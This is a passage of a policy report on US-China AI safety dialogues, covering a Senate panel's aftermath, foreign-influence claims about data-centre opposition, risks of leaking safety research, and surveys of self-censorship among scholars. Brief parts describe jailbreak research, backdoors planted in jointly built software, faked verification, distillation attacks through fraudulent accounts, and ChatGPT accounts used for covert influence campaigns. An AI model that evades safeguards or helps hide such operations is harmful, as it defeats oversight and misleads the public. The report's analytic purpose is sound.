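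### How Tsinghua presented the event

A week after the panel, Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, published an English account that offers a small test of the worry about legitimation. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) described a "joint warning" and a "rare alignment" between the scholars. They did agree that the danger was serious, but they issued no joint text, and Zeng had openly disagreed with Krueger about where superintelligence might lead.

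Other changes were more favourable to China. The institute credited Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, although the transcript contains only his general remark about standards, technology and protocols. The institute left out his admission that Chinese regulation has weaknesses. It also reported that the participants wanted AI governance treated as a "global public good", a phrase that none of them used. According to its account, Sanders said in closing that only international cooperation could balance innovation and safety. Sanders did call for countries to work together, but the remark about balancing innovation and safety was Xue's, made when he was describing Chinese policy.

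A Chinese institution publicised the event and changed Senator Sanders's words so that they sounded more like its own dean's. But this was one news item on a university website, and it did not claim that Sanders had endorsed the Chinese government or its rules. Nobody has measured whether it affected readers' opinions.

### From the panel to data centres

On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American think tank that promotes bitcoin, published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and had earlier worked for a company that builds AI infrastructure. He opened with the Sanders panel and called it "the culmination of an influence campaign" with three parts:

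- Chinese and Russian state media, which ran stories about American data centres raising electricity prices.
- A network of left-wing American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, which opposed chip export controls and, more recently, data centres.
- European billionaires whose charities had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, some of which campaign against data centres.

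Republican politicians soon took up the charge. In *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, Portuondo (2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter on 4 June claiming "strong evidence" that opposition to data centres was partly due to foreign influence campaigns linked to China. Gizmodo reported that he and two colleagues asked the FBI and two White House science advisers for a briefing by 18 June. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department on 10 June for a full investigation, relying on Lyman's report and citing the Sanders panel (Cotton, 2026). Six House members sent the department a similar request on 21 July (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026).

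The accusations combine three claims that need different evidence: that certain people have ties to the Chinese state, that someone coordinated their actions, and that those actions changed American policy.

### Affiliation

There is good evidence of Xue's and Zeng's affiliations. Both have official posts, and Lyman lists years of their appearances in Chinese state media. In 2022, for example, Zeng wrote an article for China Daily that opposed "exclusive groups" and used one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogans. That is a fair reason to be cautious about what he says about Chinese policy, but it does not show that anyone told him what to say to Sanders.

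Lyman's account of Singham's groups relies largely on a 2023 *New York Times* investigation, which found that organisations in the network shared staff and office space and followed Chinese government positions closely. The money is harder to trace to Beijing. Lyman cites a charge sheet in which Indian police, in a case against the news site NewsClick, named the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster". A charge sheet is only an accusation, but by the end of the report Lyman calls the link "judicially identified", and Cotton wrote in his letter that "various investigations have found" it.

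The European money is mostly irrelevant to an accusation about China. Lyman's main link to China is that the Swiss-based Oak Foundation funded environmental groups that work with the Chinese government on making overseas building projects greener. He also cites a narrower count of foreign donations, in which the American Energy Institute found that twelve groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million, mostly from Swiss, British and Danish donors.

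### Coordination

Lyman presented no instruction, payment or planning document connecting Beijing to the panel. He wrote that whether the different streams "formally coordinate" was a question for the authorities. He based his argument on similarities and timing. Singham's groups and Xue had both criticised export controls, two of the groups' outlets published articles on the same day, and Sanders's bill came 107 days after more than 230 organisations demanded a moratorium in similar terms.

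Some of this is weaker than it looks. The two articles that appeared on the same day were about different subjects, Chinese technology and the war on Iran. A senator who favours a moratorium might simply read a letter from 230 organisations asking for one. Lyman also made factual mistakes about Xue. He wrote that Xue's criticism of export controls aired on Chinese television less than three months before the panel, but the broadcast he cites is from February 2025, fourteen months before. He also wrote that Xue repeated this position at the panel, but Xue said nothing about export controls there. The word "counterproductive", which Lyman attributes to Xue, comes from the broadcaster's summary of Xue's views.

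OpenAI published much better evidence of an organised Chinese effort, though it concerned social media. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely run from China, that OpenAI had banned. The operators of one group wrote prompts in Chinese asking for English comments that would appear to come from ordinary Americans angry about electricity bills. They also uploaded a report on how to build convincing accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. It could not identify the institution behind the second group, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

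In August the social media company X reported that about 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it had investigated were posting about AI and energy (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). X and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in data centres, but OpenAI's evidence is fairly convincing because the company could read the operators' prompts and drew modest conclusions. It did not connect the accounts to the panel or to any American campaign group.

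### Effect on policy

The moratorium bill existed before the panel, so the panel cannot have caused it. The panel might have improved the bill's chances, but neither Lyman nor Cotton named a vote or decision that the panel changed.

The covert accounts seem to have had almost no effect. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response, and it saw no sign that the material had spread beyond the operation. Graphika, a social media analysis company, told WIRED for *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation".

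*I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites two polls by the climate news site Heatmap. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split about having a data centre nearby, and by May 2026 opposition had reached 71 per cent. Chinese activity happened during the same period, so the timing does not rule out an effect, but posts that hardly anyone saw are a poor explanation for such a large shift. Opposition also crosses party lines. *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reports that local officials in Guthrie's deeply conservative Kentucky district have been resisting data centres.

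The most serious evidence of an effect concerns the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party that shares leaders and premises with Singham's network but does not disclose its funding. The Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign* reports that on 8 June Charlotte, North Carolina, approved a five-month moratorium after the party organised door-to-door canvassing. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's later *Anatomy of a Psy-op* counts 21 of the party's campaigns in 14 states, with results including ten moratoria, one ban and four scrapped projects.

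Door-knocking can influence a city council, but Lyman's May report had already counted at least 54 local moratoria, so even if the party deserves all the credit for its ten, most places acted without it. A better test would compare towns where the party campaigned with similar towns where it did not. Even a clear result would show only that the party was effective, not that Beijing had directed or paid for the work.

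The investigations may yet produce such evidence. Gooden and his colleagues cited a Fox News report that a grand jury was examining Singham's funding. A grand jury can compel people to hand over bank records and messages, which would be far more informative than another comparison of articles. Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that on 23 September Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, who chair the House committees on tax and on competition with China, urged the tax authorities to investigate as well.

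### Guilt by association

Cotton's letter shows how such a charge can affect people with no connection to China. He cited a panel on the "existential threat of AI" as evidence of foreign interference in data-centre policy. He gave the guests' affiliations but mentioned nothing they had said. Krueger's main argument was that researchers do not know how to reliably give an AI system the right goals, or how to check whether they have succeeded. Whether that is true depends on the state of the research, not on Xue's position in Beijing.

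Critics had some basis for connecting the panel to the moratorium bill, because Sanders had partly linked them himself. His office said the bill was meant to slow AI development, and at the end of the panel he welcomed opposition to data centres as a sign that people wanted a say. Any link to the Chinese government needed separate proof.

People who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills have come under suspicion too. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's claim that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that foreign "dark money" paid for some of it. WIRED reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary used a graphic from Lyman's report to argue that foreigners were behind resistance to his project in Utah. Cotton and Moolenaar have been more careful. Cotton granted that Americans have valid worries about energy costs,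 and Moolenaar, responding to OpenAI's findings, said that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

Nobody seems to have measured how much the charge damages arguments about AI risk. Opposition to data centres kept growing despite it. Walker cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, after all three letters, in which 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the spring. Domino Theory reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that telling Americans the Chinese Communist Party had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message". But the charge may do more harm to arguments about extinction, because people must rely more on experts to judge whether AI could escape human control than to judge a construction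 site or an electricity bill. A survey experiment could test this by showing all participants Krueger's argument and telling only half that he made it alongside two Chinese government advisers.

Some advocates already take care to avoid the association. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to interest conservatives in AI safety. He said that Washington should talk to China from "a position of strength" and that the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary. He may simply believe this, but it is also now prudent for a safety advocate with a conservative audience to say so.

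Sanders could have avoided the charge by inviting only Westerners. Days before the panel, Helen Toner had told a Senate hearing that AI companies did not know whether they could control the machines they were building, and Sanders quoted her in his opening remarks. But an American witness would find it harder to answer the question Krueger keeps hearing, which is what China would do if the United States slowed down. The chance to ask Xue and Zeng that question was the best reason to invite them, though the reason is weaker because nobody asked it.

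## Leakage: technical analyses and counts of joint papers

The organisers of the Capitol panel broadcast it live, so Xue and Zeng learned nothing there that other viewers could not. Leakage is mainly a danger of closed technical meetings, where researchers may discuss unpublished work. Safety knowledge has other uses too, so defenders of those meetings cannot settle the matter by replying that the subject is safety and that everyone gains when a rival's AI becomes safer.

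### Safety research with other uses

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, gives several examples of safety research that also serves other purposes, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get better ratings. The method works whatever the raters value, so a developer can use it to teach a model respect for freedom and equality or loyalty to Communist Party ideology.

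Tests for dangerous abilities are more sensitive. Researchers might test whether a model can help with a cyberattack by giving it hacking tasks and scoring the results. A developer who wants a model to be better at hacking can train it on the same tasks, rewarding it each time it succeeds.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, largely so that developers can offer evidence that the model is safe. RAND notes that in a few cases this research has also inspired more efficient basic designs for AI systems. The new designs are no safer, but they suit developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls.

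A safety method can also cause harm when the recipient uses it as intended. Generals are unlikely to rely on an unpredictable AI system, but they may if safety research makes it more reliable. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes that encourage a driver to go faster. China might become a stronger military competitor, or deploy a system that is slightly safer but still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

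A dialogue could reveal much more in some of these areas than in others. Human feedback methods have been in the published literature for years and Chinese developers already use them, so the general idea can't be leaked. A participant could still give away details, such as how a company spots careless raters. Sharing an unpublished set of hacking tasks would reveal more. RAND describes what a rival could do with such knowledge, but gives no example of a Chinese developer acquiring it at a meeting.

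### Permissive action links

American officials once faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, usually a code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. It had a selfish reason to do so, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed a great many Americans.

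Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give two reasons why the sharing was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

The locks were simple, which is where the comparison with AI is weakest. A Soviet engineer who understood the lock was no closer to building a more powerful warhead, whereas a Chinese engineer who learns how an American company uses human feedback may be able to build a better model. The American government also decided in advance what to disclose, while a scientist in conversation may disclose something without noticing. So the case is a good precedent for deliberately sharing a simple safety device, but a poor one for open-ended technical discussion.

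RAND also says that earlier dealings between American and Soviet specialists helped them to cooperate on the locks. A lack of such contact later hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. RAND concludes that American experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts in AI now, even if they only restate what they already agree on, because the United States may need those relationships later.

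But RAND reports another reason the United States did not share the technology with Pakistan. American policymakers feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. With so few cases, and two explanations for one of them, it is hard to tell how much the earlier contacts mattered.

### Which research topics are riskiest to share

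Bucknall and colleagues provide a more systematic guide to what rivals can safely work on together. The study's 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and two members of the Safe AI Forum, so some have a stake in the dialogues.

They consider four risks:

- Cooperation may make AI more capable everywhere, because a technique that improves safety can improve performance too. Human feedback is one of their examples.
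- It may help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It may expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI research itself. A joint study of how AI could attack a country's computer networks, for example, might require detailed knowledge of those networks.
- It may give a hostile participant a chance to do damage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

Leakage includes both helping a rival catch up and exposing secrets. A backdoor is closer to sabotage, and AI can become more capable everywhere even when neither side has secrets to expose.

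Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to four areas of research. They judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation.

| Area | Example | Main reason for the judgement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (easier) | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | It mostly checks claims that a party has already made | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
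| Protocols (easier) | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | A government shapes the standard to suit itself |
| Infrastructure (harder) | Building a shared computing cluster | It is useful for almost any kind of AI work | A partner misuses the cluster or tampers with it |
| Evaluation (harder) | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | It may reveal how to get the best performance from a model | Joint tests give a rival access to models and testing systems |

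They do not rank verification against protocols or advise governments to avoid the harder areas. Each area contains safe and risky topics. Rivals could test models for false or biased content without revealing much of military value. They could also share general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, because it need not contain sensitive test questions.

Evaluation is harder partly because it requires elicitation, finding ways to make a model perform as well as it can. Without this skill, a tester may think a model is harmless only because they prompted it badly. But good elicitation techniques also improve the product. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. A similar discovery today could be worth money to whoever heard about it early.

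Verifying an AI agreement could itself leak information, because inspectors need some access to what they are checking. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, limits this risk by restricting the aircraft to certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm one fact about a data centre without seeing the rest. Either side could also secretly build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

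Protocols contain little technical information, but they can be used to gain influence. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese efforts to shape telecoms standards to China's advantage, though they consider such misuse the exception.

By this reckoning, the official talks of 2026 include both easier and harder topics. The proposed system for notifying the other government of AI incidents counts as a protocol. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent previewed in November counts as evaluation, and its risk depends on whether the two sides compare general procedures or share the tests themselves.

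RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues, and thinks that avoiding technical cooperation may be the safer bet. It prefers subjects like risk management, incident reporting and red lines. The United States might even learn more than it gives away about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it. (Chinese officials have their own fears about what their experts might reveal.)

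It may be hard to keep the talks to these subjects, however. If two governments agree that no model may help an amateur make a pathogen, they will soon have to decide how to test for that, and the talks will have moved from protocols to evaluation.

Neither analysis measures how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do. A detail that saves a rival an afternoon of work and a method that saves it a year would both count as helping it catch up.

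### What a leak is worth

One way to compare leaks is by how much time they save the recipient. The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

A British researcher at a workshop tells a Chinese colleague about an unpublished elicitation technique for cyberattack tests. With this tip, the colleague's laboratory gets the technique working in one month. Without it, the laboratory would have needed ten months. The calculation is simple:

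months saved = months needed without the leak − months needed with it

The leak has therefore saved the laboratory nine months. But if the laboratory was already working on the same idea and would have succeeded on its own in two months, the leak has saved it only one month. If a Western company was going to publish the technique a week after the leak, the leak has saved it about a week.

The British researcher will not know which of these is true. If he thinks there is a 75% chance that the laboratory was two months from success and a 25% chance that it was ten months away, the expected saving is three months (0.75 × 1 month + 0.25 × 9 months).

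RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. That is true, but faster research could also help the Chinese laboratory find the technique on its own. If its research ran three times as fast, the nine months would shrink to three.

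A leak can also save time without doing harm. The laboratory may use the technique to discover that its own model is dangerous and delay the release, in which case the leak has benefited everyone, much as the nuclear locks did. The method also does not work for political secrets. Research could not reveal the lowest offer an American negotiator would accept, so a leak of it has to be valued another way.

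The hardest number to estimate is how long the recipient would have taken to develop the technique without the leak, because nobody can observe it. An investigator could check earlier drafts, patent applications or job advertisements for signs of what the laboratory was already doing. A critic who leaves this number out is assuming that Chinese researchers would never have found the technique themselves.

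### Papers written with two state-backed laboratories

Most of the available numbers concern joint papers. In December 2025 the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks published "Shared Labs, Shared Harm", a study of two Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), funded by the Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that the two laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. Fox News described these co-authors as Western, but "overseas" could also include researchers in Japan or Singapore.

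Strategy Risks also looked at each laboratory's partners and at who paid for the research. The Human Rights Foundation's press release *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) counts 17 acknowledgements of American government money for SAIRI, 13 of them to the National Science Foundation. Strategy Risks argues that a Chinese laboratory can benefit from a grant without going through the usual checks, because funders rarely list it as a recipient.

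Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded SAIRI in 2018. Its director since 2020, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist from the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state company that built the policing system used in the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. SAIRI works with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and in 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies that the United States has sanctioned over abuses in Xinjiang. The provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, and the lab's partners include six military institutes.

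Some of the joint research could clearly help the police. In 2024 Zhejiang Lab and Carnegie Mellon University published work on tracking several moving objects at once, funded by the National Science Foundation and the US Navy. Zhejiang Lab was also a formal partner in a University of Bath programme on recognising people by the way they walk.

Other examples are weaker. The press release describes AlphaTracker as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals", but omits that researchers developed it to study animal behaviour, which NTD mentions. The software may well be adaptable to people, but the press release does not report that anyone has adapted it.

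Neither laboratory appears to take part in the safety exchanges. They are not members of CnAISDA and did not host the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025. The host was Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is easily confused with SAIRI. Xinhua Silk Road reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, spoke at the Venice dialogue in September 2024, and that one of its young scientists joined a discussion of AI risks at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. A researcher from SAIRI or Zhejiang Lab may have attended a closed workshop, since these often keep their attendance lists private, but the study of these two laboratories is not evidence about the dialogues.

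### Why a joint paper is not a leak

Anyone can read a published paper, including Chinese laboratories that had no part in it. If a joint paper helped the Chinese police, it might have helped them just as much had all its authors been American. The Chinese co-author may also have supplied the main idea, in which case the American co-authors gained the knowledge.

Leakage is more likely through the work around a paper than through the paper itself. Co-authors exchange computer code, raw data and accounts of failed experiments, and they may never publish any of it. A count of papers doesn't measure these exchanges. It can also mislead about who worked with whom, because an author may have moved to a Chinese laboratory after finishing the research.

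*Safeguarding Academia*, a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), gives a clearer example of harmful transfer because it identifies what was shared, who received it and how it was used. A professor at an American university shared genetic data with Chinese researchers, and the Ministry of Public Security later used the data to profile and monitor Uyghurs.

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on research partly funded by the US Defense Department, also goes beyond counting joint papers. It describes work on hypersonic flight with a Chinese university that supports the military's hypersonic weapons programme, and research on nitrogen that allegedly contributed to more powerful explosives. To establish that a partnership caused an advance, an investigator would still need to show that the Chinese scientists could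 not have got the knowledge from publications or discovered it themselves.

Researchers can also make the counts more informative by narrowing the search. Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *AI Entanglements*, searched for European-Chinese papers on subjects such as biometrics and emotion recognition whose Chinese authors worked for the police or bodies close to them. This finds worrying papers more efficiently than counting a laboratory's entire output, which may include medical imaging and astronomy, but it is still only a way of choosing papers to investigate.

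A database cited by MERICS, Arcesati's institute, contains 64,325 joint US-Chinese AI publications from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as the United States produced with Britain. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has also been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

More recent evidence on the trend is mixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, before the network began to split into rival groups. But WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found little change at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, where 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors from both the US and China, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. Both findings could be right, since one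 conference may stay international while the wider field divides.

### Larger channels

Chinese developers can obtain Western knowledge in several ways without a safety dialogue. The simplest is to read what Western researchers publish. The newsletter ChinAI describes a Chinese report on AI safety and security whose four authors came from the think tank CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The report cites a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. An author from the police ministry could use this research without meeting the people who did it.

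Hiring can transfer knowledge that is never published, such as an experienced engineer's knowledge of which approaches failed and how to organise a team. NCSC thinks acquiring talented people can be more valuable than acquiring the technology itself. It describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered American chip experts more than $300 an hour and turned out to be a front for the Chinese military. But many moves are open and legal. For example, Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist convicted in the US of lying about his Chinese funding, became a full-time professor at a Tsinghua graduate school in Shenzhen in April 2025.

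Cyber theft could transfer the most at once, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers set during training, could run the whole model without the developer's permission. Discussion at a workshop could not transfer the weights themselves, but a careless participant could help a thief by describing how a company protects them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work on security standards must not reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

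The best recent evidence concerns distillation (training one model on another's output). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Google published similar evidence. The American companies compete with the Chinese developers, but they can see their customers' accounts, which outsiders cannot.

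Chinese sources describe the same technique openly. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and produced 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model on plans that an OpenAI model had generated for coordinating teams of AI agents.

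Distillation is a normal way to make smaller and cheaper models. It is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI.

People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. None of them offered a measurement. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Knowledge also moves in the other direction. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on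 each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have been building products on open Chinese models.

### How the dialogues compare

Counts are a poor way to compare three companies' 16 million exchanges with Claude to the dozen or so dialogues. Most chatbot answers are of very little value individually, while one sentence from a well-informed scientist could save a laboratory months of work.

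Chinese developers can already read the papers, hire the engineers and query the models, so they probably learn very little more about how to build AI from a safety dialogue. But the participants may know things that have not been made public, such as a new way to test for biological risks, a company's private doubts about its safeguards, or what a government would accept in negotiations, and a dialogue can pass these on.

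NCSC lists elicitation, or drawing information out of people in apparently ordinary conversation, among the methods of foreign intelligence services. A closed workshop would suit that method well. None of the studies and investigations discussed here documents a technical secret that passed through an AI safety dialogue, but most of them examined only papers, accounts and contracts.

A Chinese laboratory would have more to gain from a visitor who talks freely if it could learn less from other sources. American companies are trying to block distillation, and they could also publish less about their safety tests.

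## Surveys of self-censorship and fear among researchers

Fear can make researchers guarded at meetings with Chinese colleagues or keep them from attending. Surveys have found that many foreign scholars of China worry about the Chinese authorities, and many Chinese-born scientists in the United States worry about American investigators.

### Scholars who study China

For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, Greitens and Truex (2019) asked China specialists about 13 kinds of trouble they might have had with the Chinese authorities in the previous ten years. In 2018 they emailed 1,967 people, mostly political scientists and historians in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Of these, 562 (28.6 per cent) completed the survey.

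The most common problem was with archives, which had refused access to 26 per cent of the scholars who used them, often on the grounds that staff were digitising the documents. About 5 per cent had had difficulty getting a visa. Consulates rarely refused formally and often just never issued the visa. About 9 per cent (51 people) said that the authorities had interviewed them, or "invited them to tea". Some of these were regular lunches with the local police. In another, four state security officers spent two hours asking a scholar about friends, daily life and churchgoing. Fourteen people reported temporary detention or physical intimidation. None described long imprisonment, but in December 2018, after the survey closed, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor.

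The 9 per cent figure may be too high, because people who had been in trouble may have been more likely to respond. If none of the 1,405 people who did not complete the survey had ever been invited to tea, the true figure would be 2.6 per cent. It could also be higher than 9 per cent if frightened people stayed silent.

The survey is also old. Truex later warned in *Researching China in Hard Times* that the findings might no longer hold, because the pandemic had stopped most research trips and China had since tightened its rules on data. For a newer survey, reported in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) translated many of the same questions and sent them to 574 China scholars in Japan in March 2025. They received 362 valid responses (63.1 per cent), so non-response bias is much less of a concern than in the earlier survey.

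| Experience or response | Mostly Western scholars, 2018 | Scholars in Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities approached a Chinese contact | 12% | 7.7% |
| An archive refused access | 21% | 7.5% |
| Temporary detention or physical threats | 2.5% | 3% |
| Censorship of a publication in China | 18% | 14.4% |
| Described the research in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Changed a project's focus | 23.7% | 13.8% |
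| Abandoned a project | 15.5% | 10.5% |

The lower Japanese figures partly reflect who was surveyed, and do not mean that China has relaxed. A quarter of the Japanese sample studied literature or philosophy, and these scholars reported less trouble than most. Only 35 per cent had visited mainland China for research since January 2020, and the rest could not have been turned away from archives there during that period.

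British evidence is more limited. Times Higher Education's *UK scholars ‘more likely to self-censor’ when teaching Chinese students* (2022) describes a survey sent to 25,000 academics in the social sciences and humanities, of whom only 1,500 answered. Forty per cent of the China specialists who answered said they censored themselves when teaching Chinese students. In August 2025 the group UK-China Transparency published an anonymous survey of 50 people in China studies, some of whom described Chinese surveillance, according to JURIST's *Report reveals Chinese influence on UK schools and students* (2025). A survey of 50 people can establish that a problem exists, but it is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

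### Influence without recruitment

A government can change what foreigners say without recruiting any of them. If it refuses a scholar a visa without giving a reason, her colleagues may guess that her article on Xinjiang was the cause, and those who need to visit China may choose other subjects. Readers then see fewer critical articles, although nobody contacted the scholars who changed subjects. Vague limits can deter more criticism than clear ones, because cautious people who don't know what is forbidden also avoid subjects that may be allowed. *Teaching Chinese Politics in the New Cold War*, a survey of university teachers, calls ambiguity a hallmark of Chinese government repression.

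The 2018 figures fit this account. Two-thirds of respondents thought their research was at least somewhat sensitive, yet 68 per cent had never had any direct sign of this from the Chinese government, and 57 per cent reported no trouble. The Japanese survey tested the effect of other scholars' misfortunes more directly. It asked whether the cases of Japan-based China scholars who had been detained or gone missing in China had affected respondents' own work. Thirty-two per cent said the cases had influenced their choice of topic at least to some degree, though such a pointed question may have prompted some people to say yes.

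Warnings often reach a foreigner through someone else. In 2018, more scholars said that officials had approached a Chinese colleague or friend about their work than said they had been interviewed themselves. A foreigner who cares little about his own visa may still drop a subject to protect a colleague in Beijing. Danger to Chinese participants therefore also increases influence over their foreign friends, who have more reason to keep quiet.

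That kind of silence may be the right choice. Many of Greitens and Truex's respondents thought it acceptable, or even a duty, to choose their words carefully in China or protect an informant, but they objected to changing their research conclusions. Seventy per cent agreed that "self-censorship is a problem in the China field". This result, the survey's best known, is hard to interpret because respondents may have meant different things by "self-censorship", and the survey did not measure how often they did each of them. Many also said they did not censor themselves. In 2018 the journalist Isaac Stone Fish wrote of "an epidemic of self-censorship" on China at American universities, a charge that Truex rejected, according to the AAUP's *Academic Freedom and China*.

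There is also evidence that the effect is limited. Only 20 per cent of respondents in 2018 said that political pressure from China had a very important effect on their research and publications, compared with 41 per cent for the pressures of tenure and promotion. Several pointed out that plenty of published work is very critical of China, and that forbidden subjects attract ambitious scholars. One of them conceded that nobody can count the articles that scholars never submitted.

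These incidents count as influence work only if someone organised them. Greitens and Truex could not tell whether they came from a coordinated policy or from local officials avoiding trouble. A county-town archivist who turns away a foreigner, for example, may not care what Americans think. The Japanese survey has better evidence of intent, because it describes an incident that local officials' caution does not explain well. One political scientist told Ito and colleagues that a Chinese diplomat had listed places the scholar had visited and people the scholar had met, and had complained about the scholar's public statements in Japan.

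Institutions can also censor researchers. Sheffield Hallam University, which the Chinese government had denounced by name in 2022, restricted Professor Laura Murphy's research on China and lifted the restriction in October 2025. It apologised only after she began legal action, according to Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Government Threatens Academic Freedom in the UK* (2025). The organiser of an AI dialogue might similarly leave police surveillance off the agenda even if no Chinese participant had objected to it.

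Surveys are worst at detecting influence that succeeds without anyone noticing, which is what Joske alleges happened at the China Reform Forum.

### Chinese-born scientists in the United States

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, and dropped the name in early 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that by then the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. Most of these cases concerned research integrity, such as failure to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. The authorities arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

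Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit formed in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations. Nobody knows how many people received it, so the response rate cannot be calculated.

Fifty-one per cent of the survey's respondents felt unsafe as academic researchers in the United States and another 21 per cent were unsure, so 72 per cent did not agree with the statement "I currently feel safe". Sixty-five per cent were worried about collaborating with China, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Sixty-one per cent had thought about leaving the country, although 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent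 had considered no longer applying for them.

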